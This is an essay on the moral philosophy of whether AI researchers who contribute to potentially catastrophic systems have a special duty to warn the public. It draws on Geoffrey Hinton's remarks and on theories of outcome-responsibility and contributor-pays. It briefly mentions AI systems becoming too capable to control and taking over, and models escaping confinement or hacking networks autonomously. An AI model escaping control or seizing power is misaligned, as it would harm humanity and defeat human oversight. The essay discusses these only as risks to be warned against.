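# Whether helping to build dangerous AI creates a duty to warn the public

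## The question, the argument and the terms

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his research on neural networks, the mathematical models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He now spends his time warning the public that this technology could end in disaster. His case raises the general question of whether people who help to build AI systems that could cause a catastrophe have a duty to warn the public, and whether their duty is stronger than other people's. Those who answer yes usually start from the premise that whoever creates a danger should help to deal with it. But anyone who knew what Hinton knows might have a duty to speak up, even if they had never trained a neural network, so it is hard to say what having helped to create the danger adds.

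Hinton joined Google in 2013 and left in May 2023, aged 75. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he told the New York Times he consoled himself with the "normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." In a public post the same day, he corrected the impression that he had left to criticise Google. He wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google" (MobileSyrup, *Google AI veteran Geoffrey Hinton leaves company to warn of AI risks*, 2023). He later told The Spectator Australia that his reasons were "complicated" and that he was finding technical work harder at his age.

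In December 2025 the publisher Jany Hejuan Zhao asked him whether he felt responsible for pushing humanity into a dangerous situation. His answer, in TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025), turned on a distinction between two kinds of regret. Guilty regret is for something you knew to be wrong when you did it, and he had none. He did feel some regret in hindsight, because AI was arriving faster than he had expected. He gave three reasons for not feeling guilty:

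- He did not know. He thought AI would be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks".
- Many people built AI. Crediting one person with a scientific advance is, he said, "nearly always nonsense".
- His absence would have changed little. Without Newton or Einstein, science would have waited a long time; without Hinton, things might have been delayed "a week or two".

He has held to this position since. In a BBC interview in January 2026, which The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’* reports, he said that AI "would have been developed without me" and that he would make the same decisions again. By November 2026, though, he had become more pessimistic in hindsight. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him as saying that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it".

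### The argument

The argument for a builder's duty to warn has three premises and a conclusion. A builder is anyone whose work advances AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, such as a research scientist or an engineer. A duty to warn is a duty to tell the people at risk, or people who can protect them, about a danger and the evidence for it.

1. Whoever contributes to a serious danger to others has a special duty to help reduce it.
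2. Builders contribute to such a danger.
3. Someone who cannot remove the danger alone can still reduce it by warning.
4. So builders have a special duty to warn.

Each of Hinton's excuses challenges a different step of the argument. "I did not know" challenges premise 1. If the special duty falls only on people who contributed knowingly, a researcher who reasonably expected AI to do good does not have it. "A week or two" challenges premise 2. It concerns marginal contribution, the difference that one person's work makes given what everyone else does. If contributing means making a difference, Hinton barely contributed. (His 2023 excuse is similar but rests on replaceability, the probability that someone else would have done the same work.) "Many people built it" is compatible with all three premises but challenges the inference from them to the conclusion, because the builders may have created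 a danger together without any one of them owing anything for it.

Some of Hinton's own remarks weaken the excuse from ignorance. In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he said he wished he had worried sooner, and recalled that the mathematician Alan Turing had implied in the early 1950s that machines smarter than people would finish us. So the idea was available before Hinton began. He told The Spectator Australia that the benefits had seemed great and certain while the risks seemed distant and uncertain. That may well be a good defence of what he did in the 1980s, but it does not apply to a researcher in 2026 who has heard the warnings and goes on building.

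Hinton's excuses also don't fit the argument. Zhao had asked about responsibility for the past, and Hinton denied guilt. The argument contains no accusation, and its conclusion is about what builders should do next. Hinton could therefore be innocent on every count and still owe a warning, and he behaves as if he does. He told Zhao in the same conversation that he now sees his mission as warning people about the risks of AI, according to the transcript in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*.

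### Where the premises are open to dispute

The main challenge to premise 1 is that knowledge does the work for which contribution gets the credit. Builders usually understand the danger better than outsiders do. Perhaps that is why they should speak, in which case a well-informed outsider owes exactly the same. Hinton's own explanation leans in this direction. In a documentary released in 2026 he says that he feels a duty, and the ground he gives is that his reputation has made him a spokesman; Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* and iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* both report the remark. He does not mention having helped to create the problem. But his case cannot settle the matter, since he owes his reputation to the very work that made him a contributor. To find out which of the two creates the duty,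 one needs cases that separate them: a contributor with no special knowledge or influence, and a bystander with plenty of both. (A bystander is someone who could help against a danger but did nothing to bring it about.)

One objection to premise 2 is that each researcher's share is tiny or replaceable. Some builders would add that their work makes the world safer on balance. Anthropic, an AI company that often talks about the dangers of its own products, is the obvious example. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, describes the company's reason for continuing as the fear that China would otherwise get there first. Hinton told her it was good that the company was at least warning people, but he was not convinced by that rationale. If the company is right, its engineers are reducing a danger that others create, and premise 2 is false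 of them. Whether the premise applies to them therefore depends largely on whether their work does reduce the danger, and they have an interest in concluding that it does.

The usual objection to premise 3 is that warnings may not achieve anything. Some of Hinton's remarks support this doubt too. After almost three years of warning people, he complained to the BBC, in the interview that The Indian Express covered, that "people aren't taking the dangers seriously enough". In November 2026 he suggested that a disaster comparable to Chernobyl, such as an AI-assisted attack on the power supply, might be what finally made people pay attention, according to Știrile ProTV. An engineer without Hinton's fame or Nobel Prize may have even less reason to expect a hearing.

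The premise withstands this objection because it requires only that a warning raise the chance that somebody acts, and Hinton told Kennedy that there are still many things people could do to prevent the worst. An engineer may also have evidence from inside a company, which Hinton no longer has since retiring from Google. The objection does show that the content of a warning matters. Telling people yet again that AI is dangerous probably does nothing to reduce the danger. A warning that includes new evidence or a request for a particular measure has a better chance of reducing it.

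Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because there is more than one way to help reduce a danger. In his conversation with Zhao, Hinton advised young researchers to work on AI safety. A builder who took that advice might say that she had done her part without ever addressing the public. The argument therefore also needs the claim that other kinds of help cannot replace warning. The natural reason to think so is that people cannot protect themselves, or demand protection, from a danger nobody has told them about. This reason is most convincing when a builder knows something the public does not.

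### How serious the danger has to be

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause harm on the scale of a whole society or all of humanity, including extinction. The harm could come from people who misuse AI, for instance to design a virus, or from systems that become more intelligent than people and take control. Experts disagree widely about how large the risk is. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, has replied that this figure is "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

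Hinton partly agrees, and has called people who are certain of either outcome "crazy". He says his percentages are not forecasts. "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk", he explains in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. He compares the risk to that of a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board if they knew the odds.

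The argument requires only a serious risk of catastrophe, not a certain one, so it has less to establish than the public dispute over percentages suggests. Huang's criticism would defeat premise 2 if it showed that the chance of catastrophe was negligible, but a lack of scientific grounds for 10% is not evidence for a figure near zero. If a sceptic divided Hinton's lower number by a hundred, the chance would still be one in a thousand, which amounts to an expected eight million deaths with about eight billion people alive. Not everyone accepts that such calculations determine what people owe one another, and someone who thinks the whole scenario is confused will reject the one in a thousand too.

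The bus comparison is imperfect in a way that matters for premise 3. Unlike a passenger who can stay off the bus after hearing the warning, a member of the public cannot avoid living on a planet where companies are building AI. Warnings about AI therefore have to work mostly through governments and other bodies with power over those companies. The open letter that Hinton and about 400 other scientists signed in October 2026 was a warning of this type. According to Constantin, the signatories want a new international organisation to set rules for confining models with hacking abilities and keep a register of escapes.

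### Kinds of responsibility

People who argue about AI builders often use the word "responsible" in several senses at once. An everyday accident helps separate these senses. Ruth carries a drum of cleaning solvent across the yard of a shared workshop. The drum leaks, and a puddle giving off harmful fumes spreads over a path the neighbours use.

- Causal responsibility means having been among the causes of an outcome, whether or not one was at fault. Ruth has it. So does the driver who delivered the drum that morning, since without the delivery there would have been no spill.
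- Outcome-responsibility means being the agent to whom an outcome's benefits and burdens are properly credited. It needs more than causation and less than blame. Ruth decided to move the drum, so it is fair that the trouble of dealing with the spill should fall on her, even if she was careful and the seal simply failed. Had a stranger shoved her into the drum, she would have been one of the causes and nothing more. Philosophers have rival theories of where this line runs.
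- Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame for what one did. Ruth is open to blame if she saw that the seal was cracked and carried on regardless.
- Remedial responsibility is a special obligation to put a bad situation right, one that not everyone shares equally. Ruth may have it because she spilt the solvent. But the caretaker may have it because cleaning the yard is his job, and a passer-by may have it because she is the only person with gloves and a mask.
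- A rectificatory duty is a duty to repair, reduce or make up for something one helped to bring about. Ruth can have such a duty. The caretaker cannot, however much his contract requires him to mop.

Hinton's denial of guilt concerns only moral responsibility. If he is right that he could not have been expected to see the danger, he is like the careful Ruth whose seal failed, and whether he is responsible for the outcome is still an open question. Defenders of the argument can therefore grant that builders did nothing wrong, as long as they show that outcome-responsibility, or some other link short of blame, is enough to give a person remedial responsibility.

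Philosophers dispute whether rectificatory duties cover dangers as well as harms. Ruth has no injury to make up for while the path is empty, because nobody has breathed the fumes. But it would be odd to tell her that her duty begins only when the first neighbour collapses. Builders are in a similar position, since the catastrophe they might help to cause has not happened. If that catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to perform a duty that began afterwards. If rectification applies only to harm already done, the argument needs a different basis for premise 1.

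A duty is special if it binds only some people, or if it requires them to give up more than others to fulfil it. Anyone who sees a child walking towards the puddle should shout, and Ruth's duty to shout looks no different from a bystander's. But if someone has to stand by the path all afternoon and lose half a day's pay, a bystander who has told the neighbours what she saw may probably go to work, while Ruth must stay. So builders can have a special duty to warn even if everyone who knows of the danger has some duty to warn. Contributing to a danger might not affect whether a person should speak, but it might considerably increase how much she should be ready to give up to do so.

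Hinton's example is little help on that last point, because he was about to leave his job anyway. He told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75, and that he timed his departure from Google so that he could speak freely. A thirty-year-old engineer who would lose her income and her prospects in the field by speaking is a much harder case. In cases like hers, a special duty would require more than an ordinary one.

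## The argument from outcome-responsibility

If builders have a special duty even when they did nothing wrong, something other than blame must connect them to the danger. In *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, a 1998 lecture to the British Academy, the Oxford legal philosopher Tony Honoré argues that anyone who takes credit when her choices turn out well must also answer for them when they turn out badly, even if she was not to blame.

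### Taking the rough with the smooth

Everyone who acts takes a chance, because results depend partly on luck and on other people. A business manager whose market happens to rise gets credit for the profits, although she did nothing to make it rise. Honoré argues that she cannot then disown the losses when the market falls, a principle he calls "taking the rough with the smooth". Anyone who controls a situation in which they may gain or lose can keep the gain, but must bear the risk of the corresponding loss. Lawyers developed the principle for sales and employers' liability, and Honoré thinks it closely resembles a principle of distributive justice.

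Builders are rewarded when AI works. Hinton accepted his Nobel Prize, and researchers without prizes still receive salaries, shares and standing in their field. If their work has also made a catastrophe possible, then by Honoré's principle they must answer for that too. Refusing the credit would not release them, because Honoré holds that responsibility for one's own conduct attaches automatically, and his principle covers anyone who *may* benefit, even if they don't take the benefit.

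Honoré's second reason concerns identity. His example is Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who later became president. In prison, Havel wrote a letter asking for his release that came close to what the authorities wanted to hear, and they released him and used the letter to discredit him. He blamed circumstances until five years later, when he was in detention again and accepted the mistake as fully his own, including the part he had not intended. Honoré concludes that people need to accept responsibility for even the unintended results of their acts if they are to see their lives as their own. A builder who blames the danger entirely on competition between companies is blaming circumstances, as Havel did.

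The word "corresponding" limits the argument, however, because the gain and the loss have to come from the same situation. On this argument, a researcher honoured for software that reads X-rays owes nothing for a hacking model that made no use of her work. It is harder to decide which losses correspond to the gains of someone who invented a general method that the whole field relies on.

Honoré also asks for less than the argument for a duty to warn requires. He says the responsible person must try to put the bad outcome right, for example by acknowledging it and apologising, and that this may be all she owes. An apology after a catastrophe would be worth little, and no builder could pay for the damage. If she is to take on any of the burden, she has to do so beforehand, while harm can still be prevented, and telling people about the danger is an obvious way. But this extends Honoré's argument,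 since he was mainly discussing outcomes that had already happened.

### Gambling and losing

The political philosopher David Miller took up Honoré's idea. Alexa Zellentin's *Outcome Responsibility* (2018) explains his version with an example. A gardener lights a bonfire and takes every reasonable precaution, but the wind carries a spark to her neighbour's shed. Nobody should blame her, yet most people would expect her to apologise and pay. In Miller's words, she has "gambled and lost". If she does not pay, the neighbour, who took no gamble, has to.

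Miller's other example is an unusually clumsy person in a shop full of cut glass. She cannot control her elbows, but she knew that when she chose to go in. In both cases Miller bases responsibility on an earlier decision that the person did control. This reasoning can apply to builders, who rarely control what others do with a system years later but did decide to work on it. A person is not outcome-responsible if she was deranged, manipulated or coerced when she made the decision. An engineer whose employer lied to her about the purpose of her code could therefore argue that she is not outcome-responsible for the harm it causes.

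Zellentin adds that outcome-responsibility alone does not create a duty to repair. The victims' loss must also be wrongful, either because the act was wrong or because it infringed their rights despite being permissible. A catastrophe would plainly infringe people's rights. It is more contentious whether exposing people to the risk of a catastrophe does too, and a builder could deny that it does while accepting everything Miller says about the bonfire.

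### The connection theory

Miller (2001) decides who must put a bad situation right by looking for connections between the people in trouble and those who might help. He first proposed this "connection theory" in *Distributing responsibilities* and developed it in his book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). The theory has six factors, which Stephanie Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, treats as separate sources of moral reasons to act. The factors are causal responsibility, outcome-responsibility, moral responsibility, capacity (being able to help), benefit (gaining from the bad situation) and community (having a tie such as family or nationality to the people in trouble).

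Suppose an AI company is about to release a model that could help criminals shut down a country's power supply. A senior researcher designed the training method. A junior engineer, hired last year, maintains the software that stores the data. A citizen with no link to the company has read about the model in a newspaper. The table scores each person on each factor from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The scores are only illustrative, since Miller gives no numbers. They assume that nobody has done anything wrong, to show how much responsibility remains without blame.

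| Factor | Senior researcher | Junior engineer | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome-responsibility | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Moral responsibility | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capacity | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Benefit | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Community | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 6 | 3 |

Capacity is the hardest factor to score. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019) reports Miller's remark that capacity combines how effectively someone can help with how much they would sacrifice by helping, and that these may conflict. The engineer scores 1 because he has seen test results that would interest a regulator but could lose his job for passing them on. The citizen also scores 1, because she can write to her representative at no risk but knows only what the newspaper printed.

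The senior researcher scores at least as high as the others on every factor and higher on most, so she ranks first however the factors are weighted. The engineer also ranks above the citizen, although this depends on their tie on capacity. If his contract threatened him with ruin, his capacity score might fall to 0, and his rank relative to the citizen would then depend on the weights.

The weights matter even more if an outside security expert replaces the citizen. She had no part in building the model, but she has tested it and ministers take her calls. If she scores 3 for capacity and the same as the citizen on everything else, her total is 5 and the engineer's is 6. If capacity counts double, her total is 8 and his is 7.

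Miller offers no rule for weighting the six factors. Dzah (2017), in *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice*, reads him as weighing them equally, which would put the engineer first. But Thom Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, quotes Miller as saying that "there is no algorithm" and that we have to rely on our intuitions about the factors' relative importance. If that is right, the theory cannot determine whether the engineer or the expert has the stronger duty.

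Collins adapts one of Miller's examples to show how the weight of each reason depends on the situation. A climber is hurt and needs help getting down the mountain. If the injury is serious, the strongest member of the team should perhaps go with him. If it is slight, his closest friend might be the right person, or whoever caused the injury. A possible catastrophe resembles the serious injury, so capacity should probably count for a lot, which favours the expert. But Collins also suggests that a duty based on capacity may give way when helping becomes very burdensome, while one based on moral responsibility hardly weakens. Collins does not say whether outcome-responsibility withstands burdens in the same way, but if it does, contribution matters most when speaking out is very burdensome.

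Brooks's more basic objection, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* (2002), is that the theory allows states that are causally and morally responsible for suffering elsewhere to escape remedial responsibility. Builders could escape it in a similar way. If the senior researcher retires and loses touch with the field, her capacity falls, and the duty might pass to the expert, who did nothing to create the danger. One reply is that the list of factors allows several people to have remedial responsibility at once. Still, Brooks is right that the theory treats contribution as one reason among six, and the other five can outweigh it. The theory therefore supports the premise that contributors usually, but perhaps not always, have a special duty, and the argument for a duty to warn uses a stronger premise than that.

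### How should I act?

Brooks and Miller both ask how to distribute a burden among several candidates. In *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, Robert Adams (2014) instead takes the agent's perspective and asks how I should act in view of "my particular relation to this actual or possible outcome", leaving aside how others should judge or treat me. Knowing that an outsider is better placed to speak does little to help a researcher answer this question for herself.

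Adams argues that a person can become responsible without fault by doing something dangerous, such as driving a car. He borrows a case from Honoré in which a pedestrian darts into the road, entirely through his own fault, and a careful driver hits him. The driver must stop, send for an ambulance and give what help he can. A bystander might rightly feel some responsibility to help too, but Adams says that it falls "more clearly and more stringently" on the driver. He reasons that the driver was responsible all along for protecting other people from his driving, and that helping the injured man extends that responsibility.

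This suits AI builders better than Honoré's lecture does, because the duty exists before anyone is hurt. It also suggests how to divide the duty among them. Adams describes a building contractor who shares responsibility for delays with his subcontractors but bears more of it because he controls the whole project. Likewise, someone who directs the training of a model would bear more responsibility than someone who maintains its data store.

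Drivers can pass much of the cost of an accident to an insurer. Builders of dangerous AI can't insure against a catastrophe that might leave nobody to pay or be paid, so they have to rely on precautions. Warning the public is one precaution, but Adams does not think a warning fully meets the responsibility of those who create a risk. In his example, a city removing hazardous waste warns residents to stay indoors, but one man forgets, goes out to exercise and damages his lungs. Adams thinks the city still owes the man help, because its project made an ordinary lapse of memory so dangerous.

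An opponent could reply that a driver's responsibilities come from licences, traffic laws and a shared understanding of what driving involves, and that society has given AI researchers no comparable role. Adams agrees that responsibilities are social arrangements, but he thinks some bind people who never agreed to them, because others depend on those people. In his most extreme example, a slave made to care for her master's child may have a real responsibility to the child despite the injustice of her position. The public depends on people inside AI companies for early news of what a system can do, but much more loosely than the child depends on the slave, so the comparison gives the argument only modest support.

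The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. Everyone who sees it will be sad, but the driver will feel something more, which Williams called agent-regret, because *he* did it. Adams explains why this feeling is appropriate with an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a rescuer accidentally drops someone from a twelfth-storey window. If she felt no worse than the onlookers, we would doubt that she had cared much about succeeding. Hinton's regret without guilt may be a mild case of agent-regret.

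Feeling agent-regret does not prove that one has a duty. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry raised a related objection to Honoré, who had said that people with limited abilities would rather accept responsibility for their failures than count as less than competent. Perry asked why that wish should justify a general practice of holding people responsible. Zellentin answers that the practice rests on what human agency is like, since people decide to act knowing that their abilities sometimes fail them. Agent-regret is then a sign that people recognise a connection to what they have done that is weaker than blame, but it cannot show how much that connection requires of them.

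Adams' final example is about nuclear weapons. He was a young child when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and had no part in the decision. Yet he says "we" dropped the bombs, and thinks that dwelling on his innocence would change the subject from the victims to himself. A builder who answers every question about the danger by saying she is not to blame may be right, but she likewise changes the subject from the danger to herself.

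### The excuse of ignorance

Outcome-responsibility does not depend on fault, but on Zellentin's account, both Honoré and Miller hold that ignorance can sometimes remove it. They count someone as having gambled on an outcome only if she could have found out about the risk, could reasonably be expected to do so, and ought to have considered it before acting. Zellentin imagines a woman at a traffic light whose vintage dress makes her look like a driver's lost love, so that he crashes. She did not gamble, because nobody could expect her to think of that. Dzah quotes Miller as limiting responsibility to consequences "that a reasonable person would have foreseen". Honoré's lecture, where he says that Oedipus killed his father although he had no idea who the man was, gives the impression that ignorance removes only blame.

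So a builder's ignorance removes her outcome-responsibility only if no reasonable person in her position would have foreseen the danger. In that case she is merely one of the causes of the harm. If she could have learnt of the danger by reading a little, she remains outcome-responsible and may also deserve blame.

The date of the work therefore matters. Someone who trained a small neural network in 1985 might have come across Turing's remark about machines surpassing people, but one speculative remark hardly made a catastrophe reasonably foreseeable. According to Zellentin, Honoré also requires the harm to be of a kind that figured in the original assessment of the risks. By that standard, the pioneers of the 1980s are probably not outcome-responsible for the danger. Anyone who has worked on advanced AI since Hinton began his public warnings in May 2023 is in a different position. If she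 reasonably judged the risk small and worth taking, she escapes blame, but like the gardener she has still gambled. People who worked in both periods are responsible for at least their later work.

Arthur Ripstein thinks Honoré and Miller's limit on outcome-responsibility includes too many consequences. He argues that a consequence cannot express someone's agency if it played no part in her deliberation, even if she should have thought of it. On his view, we could blame a careless builder for her carelessness, but she would not be responsible for the danger itself.

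Zellentin worries that they include too little. She draws on Joseph Raz's idea of a sphere of secure competence, the range of things we know we can normally do successfully. People who act outside it know there may be risks they don't understand. She thinks, for example, that ignorance of the exact risks would not excuse people who try geo-engineering, or large-scale intervention in the climate. They "take a deliberate gamble with regard to the well-being of others". Today's AI builders are in much the same position, since nobody fully understands how the largest models work. The pioneers didn't fully understand their networks either, but they had little reason to think this put anyone at risk.

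Excusing the pioneers because they did not foresee the danger raises a problem. Many of them did not foresee how well AI would work either, and Hinton says it arrived faster than he expected, yet they accept credit for the success. If they are responsible for a success they did not foresee, they seem to be responsible for the unforeseen danger too. They could reply that they were aiming at the success, whereas the danger is a side effect. This reply is fair if the danger comes from criminals who misuse a model, but it is less convincing if the danger is that machines become too capable to control, because the pioneers were trying to build capable machines.

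Whichever view is right, the excuse concerns what a builder knew when she did the work, while a duty to warn depends on what she knows now. If the gardener had no reason to expect wind but now sees the shed smoking, she has to raise the alarm, and her failure to foresee the fire does not excuse silence. But a guest who saw the smoke would have to raise the alarm too. A pioneer who could not have foreseen the danger may therefore owe a warning mainly for reasons that apply to any well-informed person, while a researcher who carried on after the warnings also owes one because she chose to take the risk.

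## The argument that contributors should pay

Another argument for a builder's duty is based on the harm she helped to cause, whether or not she took a risk in doing so. Under the contribution principle, those who contributed to a harm have a special responsibility to address it. The principle is also called "contributor-pays" when applied to costs.

The principle is part of a debate about why people in rich countries should help the poorest people in the world. Judith Lichtenberg's *Responsibility for Global Poverty* contrasts two answers. Peter Singer argues that the rich should help because the poor suffer greatly and the rich could help them without giving up anything nearly as important. Thomas Pogge argues that the rich should help because they collaborate in imposing unfair international rules, and so are partly to blame for the poverty.

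Lichtenberg points out that these arguments have opposite weaknesses. Few people deny that you should repair harm you have caused, but many deny that rich countries caused global poverty. Singer avoids that dispute, but some libertarians reject his moral premise because they think nobody has to fix problems that others created. A builder with libertarian views might likewise accept that she should warn people about dangers she creates, but deny that her work is dangerous.

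Christian Barry (2005), in *Applying the contribution principle*, states the principle that we are responsible for addressing or preventing severe deprivation, such as hunger, insofar as we have contributed or are contributing to it. Because the principle includes prevention, it covers dangers as well as harms.

### From causing to paying

The best-known principle related to Barry's is the polluter-pays principle. In *Who is responsible for the climate change problem?*, Megan Blomfield (2023) illustrates it with several companies that have dumped toxic waste into a community's water supply. Most people would say that the companies should clean it up. For climate change, defenders of the principle usually want polluters to pay only for emissions beyond a fair share, because everyone has to emit something to live.

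To conclude that the companies should pay because they caused the problem, we also need to compare them with the others who might bear the burden. Once the water is poisoned, either the residents suffer from drinking it, or the taxpayers or the companies fund a clean-up. The residents and taxpayers had no control over the dumping, while the companies did and presumably saved money by it. Robert Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, adds that if other people pay, polluters have every reason to carry on.

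Barry offers a further reason in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (2019), a reply to critics of a book he wrote with Gerhard Øverland. Someone in severe need can tell the person who harmed her that she would be fine if he had not been around, but she cannot say this to a bystander who merely failed to help. Barry calls what the person who harmed her did "giving rise to cost", and thinks it explains why contributors owe more than bystanders.

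When a polluter pays a fine, the public gains the money the polluter loses. When an engineer warns a regulator about her company's model, the public gains information, while she may lose her career. She might prevent a disaster with an email and lose almost nothing, or she might ruin her career and achieve nothing. How much she suffers is therefore a poor measure of whether she has met her obligation. The principle that contributors should pay makes more sense as a guide to how much she should be prepared to lose if an effective warning requires it.

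Another advantage of money is that anyone can contribute it. Blomfield notes that those responsible for climate change might do their part by paying for other people's efforts, and a builder could similarly pay a colleague's legal fees. But if the builder is the only person willing to reveal a test result, paying someone else's legal fees will not make it public.

### Suspecting that one contributed

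Suppose a researcher, Maya, found a way to train neural networks with a fifth less computing power. Two years later, her company has a model that can break into computer networks without human help. Maya cannot tell whether her work made this model possible. Without her method, the company might not have been able to afford the training, or it might have bought more chips.

Courts deal with uncertainty of this kind by adopting rules of evidence, and Barry thinks that ethics needs such rules too. Barry and Peterson, in *Dealing Fairly with the Costs to the Poor*, distinguish three:

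- The burden of proof settles who has to show that someone did or did not contribute.
- The standard of proof settles how strong the evidence has to be.
- Constraints on admissible evidence settle which kinds of evidence count.

Their example is a factory that releases a chemical which may be making children at a nearby school ill. In a criminal trial, most people would want the prosecution to meet a very high standard, perhaps using only rigorous studies of disease in humans. In a civil trial, it might be enough to show that the chemical more likely than not contributed to the illness, and studies of animals might count. A regulator might need only slight evidence to halt further releases until somebody has studied them. And if the owner is asking what she ought to do, merely suspecting that she contributed may be reason enough to help pay for the children's treatment.

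Barry and Peterson say that no set of rules is the natural default, and that the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A Type 1 error is holding someone responsible who did not contribute, and a Type 2 error is letting off someone who did. They calculate that if the United States wrongly concluded that it had harmed poor countries in the financial crisis, and gave them 0.7% of its stimulus package, it would lose about $4.9 billion, the cost of about 11 days of war in Iraq. If it wrongly concluded that it had not harmed them, and so did not help, the poor would lose far more. Barry therefore thinks we should err in favour of those who suffer, so that even people who "merely suspect that they may have substantially contributed" should do something.

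This reasoning can be expressed as a formula, although Barry and Peterson do not give one. Let *p* be the probability that Maya contributed substantially, *W* the cost of having her warn people if she did not, and *S* the cost of letting her stay silent if she did. The expected cost of asking her to warn is (1 − *p*) × *W*, and the expected cost of letting her off is *p* × *S*. She should therefore treat herself as a contributor if

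*p* > *W* / (*W* + *S*).

If wrongful silence and an unnecessary warning are equally bad, the threshold for warning is 50%, as in a civil trial. If wrongful silence is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%.

How much evidence Maya needs depends on the kind of warning she is considering. She risks little by telling a regulator what she knows, so a suspicion is enough. If she publishes confidential test results, she may lose her career and might help criminals, so she needs better evidence. Barry and Peterson's argument is easiest to accept for a rich country that would hardly notice the cost of a mistake, but Maya would feel the effects of one. She does not, however, have to work out what would have happened without her. Records showing that the company used her method to train the model would give her more than a suspicion.

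The formula also leaves out a difference between poverty and AI. Nobody doubts that the poor are hungry, and Barry's question is only who contributed to their hunger. Maya is unsure both whether she contributed and whether the model will hurt anyone. Barry and Peterson say their presumption in favour of victims would be implausible for ethical responsibilities in general, and defend it only where people face severe deprivation. A catastrophe would be severe enough, but Maya still needs some evidence that it could happen. Even the regulator who halts the factory's releases has some evidence of harm, though it is slight.

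A critic could add that if mere suspicion is enough, contribution hardly matters. The reason for erring in favour of the poor is that they are so badly off, which is also Singer's reason for helping them. Barry and Peterson can reply that the factory owner's suspicion gives her more reason to help than she would otherwise have. This seems right, but a faint suspicion should presumably add less than a strong one. If Maya thinks there is a 10% chance that her work mattered, it would be odd to expect her to give up as much as someone who knows their own work did.

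### Contributing without doing wrong

Julio Montero rejects Barry's principle in *Global deprivation—whose duties?* (2008). He argues that someone who causes a bad situation has a special responsibility to bear its costs only if she violated a duty not to cause it. Maya broke no law, and she hoped her method would save electricity. If Montero is right and she violated no moral duty by doing the research either, she has no greater duty to warn than anyone else who knows what the model can do.

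Barry and Peterson partly agree with Montero. Their principle for the financial crisis is contributory fault, which they model on tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. A driver who swerves to avoid a child and hits a parked car is not liable for the damage, because a reasonable person would have done the same. By that standard, Maya is liable only if she was careless and her carelessness helped create the danger.

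But people can owe something for harm they caused without doing wrong, like the gardener whose bonfire set fire to a shed. Jubb thinks you must pay if you leave your dog in the garden for an hour and it destroys your neighbour's washing. Montero could reply that you did violate a duty to make sure your dog damages nothing. But if people can violate such a strict duty without being careless, builders may have a similar duty to make sure their systems kill nobody.

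Barry gives a case closer to that of an engineer who stays at an AI company because she needs the salary. Susan is one of many people whose waste poisons a river and harms a woman downstream. Barry thinks Susan owes the victim compensation even if she had to dump her waste to keep her job and was justified in doing so.

In the examples of the washing and the river, the harm has already happened, but a blameless contributor can also owe more than a bystander before anyone is hurt. Ruth, whose drum leaked, had to stay by the path and warn the neighbours even if it cost her half a day's pay.

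Defenders of the contribution principle can also accept Montero's condition and argue that some builders meet it. Research can be legal and still be morally wrong, and Montero considers the reply that states have a duty not to do things that may cause severe deprivation. Everybody exposes others to some risk, for example by driving, so there cannot be a duty to impose no risk at all. But Blomfield's discussion of fair shares suggests a weaker duty not to impose more than a fair share of risk. She thinks people can unjustly exceed their fair share of emissions without being to blame, and perhaps without knowing it. A company that exposes everyone on Earth to a small chance of death, without asking them and largely for its own profit, probably exceeds any fair share of risk.

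It is less clear that Maya does, since she contributed only a cheaper way to train models. The reply also weakens the appeal of the contribution principle, which was partly that builders could accept it without admitting to any wrong. A builder who decides that her work wrongs people has a reason to stop doing it as well as to warn them.

### Jubb's alternative

Jubb agrees with Montero that contributing is not always enough, but he thinks wrongdoing is the wrong test. He imagines a neighbourhood where a supermarket opens and people switch to it because it is cheaper. The local shops close, and their owners may fall into poverty. The shoppers contributed to this, but they have no special duty to support the shopkeepers. Jubb thinks society as a whole should support them through a social safety net.

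To explain the difference between shoppers and polluters, Jubb uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. Under this theory, we consider the strongest objection that any individual could make to each way of sharing the burden of a harm, and choose the arrangement for which that objection is weakest. Jubb concludes that contributors should pay for a serious harm if they could have avoided contributing with relatively little sacrifice, if paying would not cripple them and if making them pay would not have "chilling effects", making people too cautious. For example, if doctors had to pay for every mistake, they would refuse to perform risky operations and patients would suffer.

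Shoppers could avoid contributing only by tracking the distant effects of everything they buy, whereas factory owners can dispose of their waste in another way. Maya is more like a factory owner, because a researcher with her skills can probably find other well-paid work. Jubb would not expect her to ruin herself, but most warnings would not ruin her. The chilling effects of her duty are harder to judge. It might put people off dangerous research, which might be welcome. But engineers might also avoid safety tests so that they never find anything they would have to disclose, which would leave the public worse off.

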